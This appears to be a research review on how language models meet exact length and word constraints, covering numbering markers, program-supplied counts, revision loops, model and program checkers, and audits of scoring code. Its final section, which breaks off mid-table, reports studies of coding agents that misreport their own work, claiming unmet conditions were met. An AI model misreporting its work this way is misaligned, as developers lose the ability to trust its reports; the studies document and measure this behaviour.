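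Akinfaderin and colleagues also report that their method made story lengths less accurate for five of the six models. But the story prompt asked for an outline and never told the model to number anything, so this result isn't evidence against numbering. Their token counts are also a doubtful guide to how many tokens numbering takes. Qwen 2.5 7B used only 2% more tokens with the method, averaging 132 per summary. The target lengths averaged about 1,100 words, and a numbered draft of that length would take well over 2,000 tokens, so the model can rarely have written one.

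The final `<0>` is in effect a claim that the output complies. If a model always writes it, the chance that an output ending in `<0>` complies is just the model's overall compliance rate, which for GPT-4.1 was 94% on free text in English and 39% on LIFEBench.

The whole sequence of markers is more informative, because anyone can look for a skipped number or a missing word by comparing neighbouring markers. A program could just as easily count the words, but a model checking its own text would benefit more, since it could replace one long count with many small comparisons. None of these studies tested whether models catch their own faulty markers.

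### Which units to number

Markers help with the unit they label and can make others worse. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for texts with set numbers of words, sentences or paragraphs, and tried each kind of marker on each kind of target. The table gives the average miss:

| Markers | Words | Sentences | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| After each word | 4.8 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
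| After each sentence | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.8 |
| After each paragraph | 21.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

Markers seem best suited to counting sentences, where they cut the error by three quarters and a text needs few of them. But a request for 200 words in exactly ten sentences would need two sets of markers, which Wang and colleagues did not try. The method also needs a capable model, since two of the three small open models they tested became less accurate with markers.

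Ordinary numbering also writes the count of list items into the text, and it looks natural in the finished version. Short lists may not need it. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues asked seven open models from 2024 and 2025 to count the items in lists of 3 to 15 common words, and accuracy ranged from about 30% to 89%. One model was always right with ten items but only 5% of the time with eleven, because it tended to answer with an even number. In *The Position Curse* (2026), newer Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters counted lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly.

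When there are many items, counting the entries in a model's list is much more accurate than relying on the total it states. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) had GPT-6.1 and Sonnet 5.5 list the objects in crowded images and state how many there were. The lists were off by an average of 0.04 objects for GPT-6.1 and 0.02 for Sonnet 5.5, while the totals stated in the same responses were off by 7.78 and 10.48. Numbering the items would put a running total in the list, though the numbering could still go wrong in the same ways as a countdown.

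Letters are the most awkward unit to mark, because a 200-word paragraph would need almost 1,000 markers and the model would have to spell out every word. The nearest test uses Chinese characters, since one token often covers several of them. DeepSeek-V3 hit the exact length in 86.8% of its English texts but only 1.0% of its Chinese ones, while Qwen3-8B did slightly better in Chinese (78.0%) than in English (72.1%).

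A model counting the e's in a paragraph could save space by numbering only those letters. But if it overlooks an "e", the numbering continues without a gap, so finding the mistake means searching the whole text again. A missing number is easier to spot when every word is supposed to have one.

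## Giving the model an exact count

When a model writes a count into its own text, it can skip a number or cover two words with one marker. A program makes neither mistake, so it seems sensible to let a program count and give the model the result. Yuan and colleagues distinguish four abilities. The program takes over two of them, identifying and counting the words, which leaves the model to plan the text and fit it to the target. Researchers have tried giving the model a running count while it writes, and a full report on each finished draft.

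### A running count at sentence ends

Xiao and colleagues pause the model after each sentence while a counter inserts the length so far, in a string like `<used_tokens=57>`. They explain the string in the prompt. Unlike MarkerGen, this method never interrupts a sentence or needs a separate draft, and it uses about a fifth as many tokens.

The table shows how the counts affected Qwen3-8B's summaries of government reports. "On target" means within ten words or tokens of the target, or exactly the right number of sentences. DeepSeek-V3 scored quality out of 5.

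| Unit | Average miss, plain request | Average miss, with counts | On target, plain request | On target, with counts | Quality, plain request | Quality, with counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 60.6 | 21.2 | 6.1% | 47.5% | 4.95 | 4.93 |
| Tokens | 52.0 | 22.8 | 15.2% | 58.2% | 4.96 | 4.84 |
| Sentences | 3.8 | 0.6 | 35.6% | 79.5% | 4.91 | 4.82 |

The counts cut the average miss by about two thirds, to 21 words, with almost no loss in quality. The gaps between counts explain only part of the remaining error. If sentences average 25 words, a model that always stopped at the sentence end nearest the target would miss by about six words on average. Qwen3-8B received the exact count after every sentence and still missed by much more, so it must often have stopped too early or carried on too long.

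This is starker in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. With token counts, the share of its summaries within ten tokens of the target rose from 11.9% to 21.4%, but its average miss also rose, from 58.2 to 61.3 tokens, because the remaining summaries were further off on average than before.

Quality suffered more when the task was to answer general questions at length. When Qwen3-8B was given token counts, its score fell from 7.83 to 6.78 out of 10, and its average miss from the target length didn't improve. Xiao and colleagues noticed that it sometimes sacrificed the answer to reach the target length. Putting one solved example in the prompt brought the score back to 7.83 and cut the average miss from 61.0 tokens to 10.3. Training the model on its own answers with counts inserted also helped, giving a score of 8.01 and an average miss of 16.4 tokens. The counter was equally accurate in all these runs,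 so the improvement came from the model learning how to use the counts.

### Reporting everything that is wrong

Jiang and colleagues tested 19 model configurations, 12 that they ran themselves and seven that they accessed through online services. After the model finished each draft, a program checked it and gave the model a report listing every constraint the draft still violated. The model then revised, with its earlier drafts and reports still in the conversation, until a draft passed or it had made eight revisions. The same fixed rules produced the report and decided whether the draft passed, so wrong or incomplete feedback can't explain a failure.

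The experiment has 480 cases for each of three families of constraints:

- Exact-length cases set a target between 10 and 500 words, taken from a human-written answer. The text must also keep three to five set words or phrases, so a draft with the right count fails if one of them is missing.
- Lexical cases require certain words to appear anywhere in the text, at given positions, or at the ends of given sentences.
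- Compositional cases set the number of sentences and either forbid some words or limit the length of each sentence.

For exact length, the report gives the current count, the target, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing phrases. These are the shares of exact-length cases in which a model had succeeded by each stage:

| Model | First draft | After 1 revision | After 4 revisions | After 8 revisions |
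|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 8.4% | 26.3% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 3.1% | 16.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

All the models nearly always fail on their first drafts, which they write before receiving a count. At that stage, GPT-5.6 Sol is less than two percentage points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. Almost all of the difference between 99.6% and 1.5% arises once the models start receiving counts.

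Eight more attempts would help somewhat even without a report. If GPT-5.6 Sol had written nine independent drafts, each with a 5.2% chance of success, at least one would have passed in 1 − 0.948⁹, or about 38%, of cases. The figure is lower if some cases are harder than others. The reports therefore made a large difference to this model. The same calculation gives just under 2% for Qwen3 1.7B, which reached 1.5%, so the reports may not have helped it.

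Even the best models usually failed to fix the length in one revision. When told exactly how many words to add or remove, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed only 29% of its failed first drafts in the first revision, and Claude Opus 5 fixed 38%. GPT-5.6 Sol then fixed 45% of its remaining failures in the second revision, 58% in the third and 75% in the fourth, perhaps because its drafts were getting closer to the target length.

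A model's size is a poor guide to whether it succeeds. Llama 3.1 8B beat Qwen3 32B by 49 points, although Qwen3 32B has four times as many parameters. In a separate test of conversation format, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 79.0% of exact-length cases with the chat format it was trained on and 47.7% with plain text. Jiang and colleagues also switched off written reasoning where they could in the models they ran themselves, and some of those models might have done better with it.

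The models ranked differently in the other families. Across all 19 models, final success averaged 42.2% for exact length, 47.3% for lexical constraints and 77.1% for compositional ones. Llama 3.1 70B beat Qwen3.7 Plus by 45 points on exact length but trailed it by 22.5 on lexical constraints. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 reached at least 98.8% in every family.

### The same draft, different revisers

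A model might revise badly only because it starts from a worse draft. To test this, Jiang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and three other open models of similar size revise identical drafts in 240 exact-length cases.

| Who wrote the draft | Success when Llama 3.1 8B revised it | Success when its own author revised it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 84.6% | 15.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | 25.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 85.4% | 8.3% |

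Llama succeeded with 76.2% of its own drafts. Given the same drafts, Qwen succeeded with 17.1%, Gemma with 33.8% and GLM with 12.9%. Llama led by at least 42 percentage points regardless of which model had written the draft. It did slightly better with other models' drafts than with its own, though those differences could be chance. The gap in success between models comes mostly from how they respond to the report, and very little from the quality of the starting draft.

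### From the report to the edit

The response to a report is easy to express in numbers. Let d be the draft's word count minus the target, and a the change in word count that the revision makes. The new error is then

d′ = d + a

Suppose the target is 200 words and the draft has 188, so d = −12 and the report asks for 12 more words. These are some of the things the model might do:

| Words after the revision (invented) | Change, a | New error, d′ | Result |
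|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +12 | 0 | Exact correction |
| 197 | +9 | −3 | Right direction, too little |
| 218 | +30 | +18 | Right direction, but further from the target |
| 188 | 0 | −12 | Same length, perhaps with different wording |
| 180 | −8 | −20 | Wrong direction |

If the model writes 197 words, it next gets a request for three more, and the process continues. If it writes 188 words again, it gets the same request as before. A model can eventually succeed with rather imprecise edits, as long as they tend to shrink the error.

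To see which of these responses are typical, Jiang and colleagues took finished texts and, for each text, asked models to add or delete 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words. They plotted each model's median change against the requested change for 24 texts, then repeated this with 48 new ones. Perfect corrections would lie on a diagonal line. Each model's curve kept much the same shape on the new texts, so these patterns are stable.

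The models revise quite differently. On the new texts, Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90% of the time and left it unchanged 6%. Qwen3 8B changed it in the right direction only 47% of the time and left it unchanged in half of its revisions. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change was zero for every request from deleting 10 words to adding 20. Qwen3 32B sometimes deleted too many words or added too few.

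Llama's edits were often crude, and 21% of them left the text further from the target. Gemma's median edits followed the diagonal fairly closely in both directions, yet it succeeded in only 29.6% of the full exact-length cases, compared with 79.4% for Llama. The median can follow the diagonal even when individual edits vary widely, and the test covers only one revision. The curves are also weak predictors of what happens over several rounds. For six of the nine models with suitable data, assuming that the length wouldn't change predicted the actual edits better than the model's own curve did.

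Jiang and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the revision begins. For Qwen3 8B, a probe correctly identified whether the text was too long or too short in 88% of held-out cases, and whether the request was for 2 words or 10 in 81%. The probes used only those two sizes, so these figures aren't exactly comparable with the 47% of edits that went in the right direction. They still suggest that the information in the report usually reaches the model's last layer, but that the model often doesn't use it in the revision.

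A further experiment distinguishes edits in the right direction from edits of the right size. Jiang and colleagues copied eight layers and the output weights from the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B into the base version, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions. The share of edits in the right direction rose from 25% to 81%, but the combined model succeeded in only 10 of 120 full cases.

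### Drafts that come back unchanged

Of the 5,272 exact-length runs that failed, 84.8% contained at least one draft identical, character for character, to an earlier one, even though the model had already received a report listing what was wrong with that text. In 55.4%, the last three drafts were all the same, and another 13.6% ended in a cycle, such as alternating between two drafts.

Among exact-length runs still failing after four revisions, repetition predicted further failure. The odds of success in the remaining four revisions were about 20 times lower for the most repetitive runs than for runs with no repeats, after adjusting for the current error and other features. More revisions rarely helped. When the researchers continued 144 selected failures for up to 32 revisions, 12 succeeded, ten of them from Llama.

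One possible cause of the repetition is the conversation itself, since a model that sees its own draft several times may become more likely to copy it. To test this, the researchers took exact-length runs that had begun to repeat and continued each one twice, once with the full conversation and once with only the task, current draft and current report.

| Model and number of runs | Increase in new drafts at the next revision | Final success, full conversation | Final success, earlier dialogue removed |
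|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (83) | 42.2 points | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| GLM-4 9B (120) | 49.2 points | 3.3% | 8.3% |

Removing the earlier dialogue made the models much more likely to write something new, and more of their edits went in the right direction. Most runs still failed. So the old drafts help keep a model repeating itself, but removing them usually wasn't enough for it to reach the target.

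On lexical and compositional tasks, removing the dialogue produced anywhere from 36 points more new drafts to 61 points fewer, depending on the model and the task. Some of the declines arose because a model had repeated itself at its first revision. Deleting the dialogue then recreates the prompt that produced the repeat, and the model tends to give the same answer. Excluding those runs turns some of the declines into increases. Final success changed by at most about six points, except in one comparison with only 11 runs.

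### Detecting a violation and correcting it

In these experiments the program detects the violation and the model only has to correct it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, approached the same distinction through training. They first trained four small open models only to count the words in a given text. The models' LIFEBench scores for writing to length hardly moved, going from 40.9 to 40.7 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 46.0 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers then rewarded the models for writing texts close to the target length. This worked better than it did for models without the counting lessons, by 3.93 points on average. Counting seems to help a model learn to control length, but it doesn't provide that control by itself. (This assumes that the lessons did teach the models to count, which the LIFEBench scores can't confirm.)

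The gap between detecting and correcting errors also appears in tasks other than counting. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), a second model that had the correct answer wrote feedback on wrong answers, but the models that received it still did not fully incorporate it. *Seq@K* (2026) describes a model that was told it should have declined an off-topic question. In all five attempts it answered anyway, changing only which painting job it recommended. Revisions that did address the feedback could still fail by breaking a requirement that the previous attempt had met. The same can happen in the exact-length cases, where a model that cuts ten words may also cut a required phrase.

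A task with a looser tolerance needs less correction. Retkowski and Waibel (2025), in *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, had Llama 3 8B revise summaries until they were within 10% of the target length, giving it only the latest version each time. For a target of 200 words, the share between 180 and 220 rose from 27.5% to 92.8% after five revisions. The average miss was still 12.9 words, so few of these summaries can have been exact. They also had the model write eight summaries of each text and kept the one closest to 200 words. This put 74.2% of the chosen summaries within the range without giving the model a count or having it revise anything.

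The failures in the exact-feedback experiment have more than one cause. The first drafts failed largely because the models lacked an accurate word count, or at least didn't use the one they had, since the best models succeeded almost every time once a program gave them the count. In many of their revisions, though, the smaller Qwen models returned the same text after being told to add a specific number of words, such as 12. A poor count can't explain those failures.

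Near misses are harder to classify. The report gives the length of the old draft, but the model has to write the text out again and gets no count of the new version until it is finished. A model that adds nine words instead of twelve may have used the report correctly and then miscounted the words it added. Many of Llama's errors look like this. Neither study combined the two methods by giving the model both a report on the old draft and a running count in the new one, which would show how much of the remaining error is still miscounting.

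Given an exact count and several tries, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 can almost always revise a text to the required length. After eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in two of 479 exact-length cases and Claude Opus 5 in five. With a single revision, both would still have failed in more than half of the cases. They also relied on the program to determine when to stop. A model using its own estimate could keep revising a correct draft or stop at a wrong one.

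## Comparing a model with a program as the checker

In the revision experiments, a program decided when a draft was good enough. A model could do that job only if it could tell texts that comply from texts that don't. It might be able to, because checking an answer often takes less work than finding one. For example, finding the factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying two proposed factors to see whether the product is right is easy.

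For countable properties, the advantage depends on the constraint. A checker can look for a banned letter or word without keeping a running total, but to check an exact word count, it must count every word before it can answer yes or no.

Suppose a checker makes an error on one word in 200, at random (a hypothetical rate). It would miss a single forbidden word 0.5% of the time, but it would count a 200-word text without error only 37% of the time (0.995²⁰⁰). A writer aiming at an exact total has to keep the same count, so the checker avoids only the work of composing the text. However, the checker can number every word as it counts, which would clutter the answer if the writer did it there.

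### GPT-4 as the judge of its own solutions

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubted that the hope applies to language models at all. If a model mostly retrieves something similar from its training, they argue, it should hardly matter whether a problem is easier to check than to solve. They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of these kinds:

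- **Game of 24.** Combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24.
- **Graph coloring.** Color the points of a network so that no two connected points match.
- **Planning.** Find a sequence of actions that rearranges some blocks (Blocksworld). A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, disguises the same problems with unrelated words, such as "succumb" for an action.

GPT-4 proposed a solution and was then asked in a separate prompt whether the solution was correct. If GPT-4 answered no, its criticism was added to the prompt for the next attempt, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a program that is always right checked the solutions instead. Another set of runs repeated the original question without feedback until the program found a correct answer.

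| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 checks | Program checks, feedback only "wrong" | Question repeated up to 15 times, program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Checking its own work helped GPT-4 on Blocksworld and hurt it on the other three tasks. Having a program check the work helped on all four. Most of that benefit came from the program identifying correct answers, since GPT-4 did about as well when the program gave it no feedback. The exception was Blocksworld, where success rose to 87% when the program also pointed out the first mistake.

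Stechly and colleagues also measured GPT-4's verdicts on larger sets of proposed solutions. Their counts give s, the share of correct solutions it approved, and f, the share of wrong ones it approved:

| Problem | s | f | s/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 79.3% | 10.4% | 7.6 |
| Graph coloring | 4.2% | 6.5% | 0.65 |
| Blocksworld | 84.5% | 18.6% | 4.6 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2.9% | 0.5% | 5.8 |

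GPT-4 was a poor checker of graph colorings, even though checking one takes a single pass over the connections. It approved only 5 of 118 correct colorings and 25 of 382 wrong ones, so a coloring it approved was less likely to be correct than the average coloring. Its criticisms often mentioned connections that didn't exist. GPT-4 was right 72.4% of the time, while a checker that rejected everything would have been right 76.4% of the time. The respectable ratio for Mystery Blocksworld is based on only five approvals.

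In the Game of 24, GPT-4 also sometimes calculated the right result but gave the wrong verdict. Given only expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but labelled only 79.1% as correct.

These experiments used one older model and involved no counting of text. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* includes a more recent test on countable properties. Models had to write texts that met up to twelve constraints at once, and programs scored the results. When three models were asked to check and revise their own output, the share of texts that met every constraint rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, and stayed the same for Claude 4.7 Opus.

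Unlike GPT-4, none of these models got worse, but two of them improved little or not at all. Some of DeepSeek's improvement may not reflect better checking, because over a quarter of its original responses lacked the tags marking the start and end of the answer, and a second pass gave it another chance to add them. The scores also don't distinguish between overlooking a violation and noticing it but failing to fix it.

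### Errors that the writer and checker share

A second check is most useful when its errors are unrelated to the writer's. Shared errors are especially harmful when checking a length target, because the writer stops when the text seems to be the right length, and a checker with the same errors is likely to accept it.

Suppose the target is T words and the writer's estimate of its own text is off by w words. It stops when the true length plus w equals T, so the true length is T − w. A checker whose estimate is off by c words then arrives at

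(T − w) + c = T + (c − w)

If the checker makes the same error as the writer, c equals w and the estimate always equals the target T, so the checker approves every text, however far its true length is from T. A program counts without error, so c is zero and its estimate is the true length.

Most checkers would fall between these extremes. If the writer's and checker's errors vary by the same amount and have correlation r, the checker's estimates correlate with the true lengths at √((1 − r)/2). That is 0.71 when the errors are unrelated and 0.22 when r is 0.9. A checker that counts as well as the writer can therefore still be almost useless for identifying which texts missed the target.

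A model tends to repeat its errors when asked again. In the test of combined constraints, three models answered each request five times, and a program counted the request as met if any of the answers passed. The five texts were nearly always different, but success rose only about two fifths as much as it would have with independent attempts, because the models tended to fail the same requests each time. This test concerned writing, but the result is consistent with *Verification Mirage*, where models were lenient towards their own errors when checking.

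### Turning an instruction into a program

A program avoids the writer's errors, but someone has to write it. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* describes a system, NSVIF, in which a model does this for each new instruction. One example asks for a text on the benefits of agile project management, with around 500 words, not counting lines that are titles. NSVIF handles it in steps:

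1. A model splits the instruction into constraints, here a topic and a length, and writes a logical formula for how they combine. In this case the formula is "topic and length".
2. The model decides which constraints depend on meaning and which ones a fixed rule can test.
3. It writes a short Python program for each constraint of the second kind. The length program has to drop the title lines, count the remaining words and put a number on "around".
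4. A model judges the topic, the Python program tests the length, and a logic solver combines the verdicts. The text passes only if the formula is true.

If a generated program crashes, the model gets three tries by default to repair it, after which a model judges that constraint too.

The researchers tested NSVIF on 820 texts written by GPT-4.1, of which 391 met all their constraints. Each instruction combined two to ten constraints, including at least one about meaning (topic or tone) and at least one about word counts, sentence lengths, keywords, titles or repeated words. To get texts that failed, the researchers usually left a constraint out of the instruction they gave GPT-4.1. One resulting text had 239 words instead of the required 540.

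Here is how five checkers did, all of them using GPT-4.1. The rates follow from the published error counts.

| Checker | Good texts approved (s) | Bad texts approved (f) | Chance that an approval is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives a verdict | 99.5% | 80.9% | 52.9% |
| Model with an optimized reasoning prompt | 55.8% | 9.6% | 84.2% |
| Model playing three roles that debate | 84.7% | 27.3% | 73.9% |
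| Model checks each constraint separately | 87.5% | 18.9% | 80.9% |
| NSVIF, with programs | 95.4% | 5.4% | 94.2% |

The first checker was nearly useless, since only 52.9% of the texts it approved met their constraints, compared with 47.7% of all the texts. But its verdicts averaged about seven tokens, too short to count anything in writing. Written reasoning cut false acceptances sharply, though the optimized prompt also made the model reject almost half of the texts that met their constraints. Comparing NSVIF with the other reasoning checkers gives a fair estimate of what the programs add.

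The paper doesn't break accuracy down by constraint, but the last two rows come close to separating the checking of counts from the checking of meaning. Both checkers split up the instruction and leave topic and tone to the model. Using programs for the rest cut wrong verdicts from 130 to 41. Not all of that improvement comes from counts, since the programs also tested keywords and titles. But the researchers single out word counts as a weakness of the version without programs, and they observed that GPT-4.1 tended to estimate them.

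Most of NSVIF's remaining errors were unrelated to counting. In all 23 false acceptances, GPT-4.1 changed the text while passing it to the checker, and the changed version met the constraints. Such a change also caused one of the 18 false rejections. Another 12 came from judgements of topic or tone, four from programs that never worked, and one from a constraint that GPT-4.1 had invented. Using software to pass the original text directly to the checker would prevent these changes.

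The programs' lead may be slightly overstated, because Python programs also supplied the correct answers for the countable constraints in this test. A generated program that made the same mistake as the official one would be marked correct.

The method also needs a capable model. GPT-4o mini put at least one constraint in the wrong category in 508 of the 820 instructions, and sometimes tested for a topic by searching for a keyword such as "education". Its F1 score, the researchers' main measure, was 37.3% with NSVIF and 66.6% when it simply gave a verdict. F1 combines the share of approvals that are right with the share of good texts approved. A lenient checker can score well on it, since approving all 820 texts would give 64.6%. With NSVIF, GPT-4o mini failed mostly by rejecting good texts, but 77% of its approvals were right, compared with 51% when it simply gave a verdict.

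Writing new programs for every instruction takes many tokens. With GPT-4.1, NSVIF used about 159,000 input tokens per text, compared with about 1,000 for a simple verdict. An existing word counter uses no tokens.

### Judging another model's text

Only GPT-4.1 was judging its own writing in these tests. When each model simply gave a verdict, the published scores imply these rates of false acceptance:

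| Judge | Bad texts approved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 (own texts) | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 81% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% |

GPT-4.1 was no more lenient towards its own texts than the other two OpenAI models were towards texts they hadn't written. That doesn't rule out shared errors, because most of the bad texts came from instructions that left out a constraint. When GPT-4.1 wrote those texts, it wasn't trying to reach a target such as 540 words, so it made no miscount that it could repeat as the checker. A fairer test would use texts in which the model tried to meet the target and missed.

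Models look much better as judges in *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a study of long conversations. Its constraints come from real chats and cover wording, style, format and numerical limits. To choose a judge, the researchers had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview write pairs of answers, one following a constraint and one deliberately breaking it. Four other models then judged the answers.

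| Judge | Good answers approved (s) | Bad answers approved (f) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, instruction version | 84.9% | 1.7% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 87.9% | 1.6% | 93.2% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 88.3% | 0.7% | 93.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.1% | 1.3% | 94.9% |

These false acceptance rates are far below those of the simple verdicts on GPT-4.1's texts. Each judge checked only one constraint at a time, and an answer written to break a rule probably breaks it plainly. A writer told to ignore a 100-word limit is unlikely to stop at 103 words. The researchers had also dropped constraints that judges often disagreed on, and three of these four models were the judges in that step. The results don't separate numerical limits from other constraints, so they can't show whether the judges could count.

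The rejections of good answers are harder to interpret, because a model told to follow a constraint may still fail, and the researchers checked only some of the answers by hand. If an answer meant to have exactly 100 words had 104, a judge that correctly rejected it would lose a point. So s may understate how well the judges recognise compliance.

### Learning the checks from examples

NSVIF writes new programs for each instruction, whereas *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) searches for a few programs that work across a whole set of tasks. It starts with a model's outputs, each labelled as passing or failing. A second model proposes small sets of Python functions to predict the labels, then edits the functions based on examples they got wrong. After 20 rounds of expansion, the method keeps the set that best matches the labels, favoring smaller sets. The final sets had one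 to six functions.

IFBench, one of their benchmarks, tests how well models follow instructions that can be checked with fixed rules. The table gives the learned checks' scores on outputs from GPT-4.1, which supplied the examples, and from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which did not.

| Model that wrote the checks | GPT-4.1's outputs, before search | GPT-4.1's outputs, after search | Gemini's outputs, after search |
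|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.5 | 59.1 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41.1 | 51.7 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5 | 42.6 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 25.7 | 39.5 | 41.5 |

The lower scores are worse than they look. They appear to be an average of two F1 scores, one for passing outputs and one for failing ones. GPT-4.1 passed 34.7% of the IFBench tasks, so on that measure a checker that approved everything would score about 26 and one that rejected everything about 39.5. GPT-5.4 mini's score rose by 13.8 points, but its checks seem to have gone from approving every output to rejecting every output. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks are close to dependable.

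IFBench's own rules supplied the labels and would score 100, so this benchmark doesn't need learned checks. The method is more promising for tasks where people can label good outputs but have no rule for recognising them. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro's result may be somewhat inflated, since the search chose its checks using the same GPT-4.1 outputs they were scored on. The test on Gemini's outputs is more demanding, but it uses the same tasks. On a benchmark of function calls, GPT-5.4's checks scored 85.1 on GPT-4.1's outputs and only 49.7 on the other model's.

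GPT-4.1's accuracy on IFBench rose from 34.7% to 51.7% when it could run the best checks on a draft before answering. The checks came from labelled answers to the same benchmark, so the gain shows that GPT-4.1 could use their results, but it doesn't show how much GPT-4.1 would improve on new tasks.

Before the functions run, a model extracts the items they need from the output, such as steps, numbers or the final answer. If the model leaves out a number, the function tests an incomplete list, so the verdict can be wrong even when the program is exact, as with NSVIF's altered copies.

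### Counting the wrong text exactly

Programs written by people have the same weakness. The study of combined constraints used fixed programs for all of its 369,753 checks, and audits found many errors in the verdicts. An audit of an earlier version, with 30 types of constraint, examined all 55,962 reported failures and disputed 5,733 of them, about one in ten. Most of the disputed verdicts had one of four causes:

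| What the model included | What the program did | Disputed failures |
|---|---|---|
| A note about how it met the constraint | Tested the note as part of the answer | 3,721 |
| Symbols for headings or bold type | Read a symbol as the first letter | 892 |
| A block of code | Treated parts of the code as sentences or paragraphs | 503 |
| A numbered list | Took the full stop in "1." as the end of a sentence | 379 |

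The notes are compliance reports. A model that wrote an essay without the letter "j" might add, "Note: I avoided the letter 'j'". The report is true of the essay, but the note breaks the rule if the rule covers the whole response. Such notes accounted for 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures to avoid a letter, so the program's results made the model look much worse at avoiding letters than it was.

The remedy was to have models put their final answer between tags and to score only what was inside. But some models quoted the instruction about the tags before they answered, and the program took the first tag it found as the start of the answer. It could then count every word correctly and still give a meaningless total, because it had started in the wrong place. In a later audit, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed a sample of verdicts and people checked the errors it flagged. The audit found that this fault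 had affected more than 7,581 scored rows. Using the last tag instead fixed the problem.

The same audit found that the program checking a logic puzzle often misread answers containing more than one block of data, which produced 1,051 false failures. Correcting this fault would have raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate on the puzzle from 15% to 59%. Among sampled near misses on sentence order or length, 33% to 59% of the failures were false because the program had treated tables and lists as prose. The researchers fixed these faults and rescored the results, but they left a known problem in a program for reading ordered lists, where about 27% of the sampled failures were false.

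Some responses still have no tags, so the program scores everything the model wrote. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags properly only 47% of the time. If it wrote 300 words of reasoning and a 50-word answer without tags, the program would count 350 words. The study reasonably treats a missing tag as a failure to follow instructions, but the resulting word count is weak evidence of whether the model can write 50 words.

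Programs can also accept texts that meet a rule but don't do what the user wanted. One constraint required a set number of code blocks, and the blocks were empty in 82.4% of the responses that passed. According to the study's description, the program requires non-empty blocks, but it evidently didn't enforce this.

Claude's audit sampled only failures that had nearly passed, so it couldn't find false acceptances or estimate how often the programs were wrong overall. People reviewed only the verdicts Claude disputed, so any error Claude shared with a program would have gone unnoticed. Two programs can also share an error if they follow the same mistaken rule. In the earlier audit, rewritten versions of the programs agreed with the originals on 99.98% of 25,000 checks, excluding those already in dispute, which is good evidence against coding mistakes but not against mistaken rules.

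A model can also check whether an instruction matches the program that will score responses to it, before either is used. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, needed thousands of reworded instructions, each with settings for its scoring program. A reworded instruction might ask for 450 words while the program still tested for 400. To find such mismatches, they gave GPT-5 mini the instruction, the settings and the scoring code. It caught 898 of 900 planted errors in the cases they used to refine its prompt. They designed the check to flag anything doubtful, even if that caused false alarms, because discarding a sound test case did little harm.

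## When coding agents report on their own work

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands as well as write text. When it finishes a task, such as repairing a login page, it writes a message about what it changed and whether the result works. This work report is a kind of compliance report, but it usually makes several claims, and few of them can be checked by applying one rule to one text. But the agent doesn't have to estimate anything a program can measure, because it can run the program.

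Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real sessions for breakdowns that a developer had objected to. A language model extracted and labelled 16,118 of them, and in 22.58% the agent had misreported the status of its own work. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, although breakdowns became less frequent overall. In more than a quarter of the misreports, the agent said it had met a condition set by the developer when it hadn't, which is the same mistake a model makes when it labels a 180-word text "(200 words)".

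### 339 disputed claims

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, took 1,221 of these misreports from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with agents. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the mistake, which left 395 claims. They compared each one with the user's request and with the session's record of commands, outputs and file changes. The record was too thin to settle 56 claims. Two of the researchers independently sorted the other 339 into eleven types, with an average agreement of 0.757 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The types form four categories:

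| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
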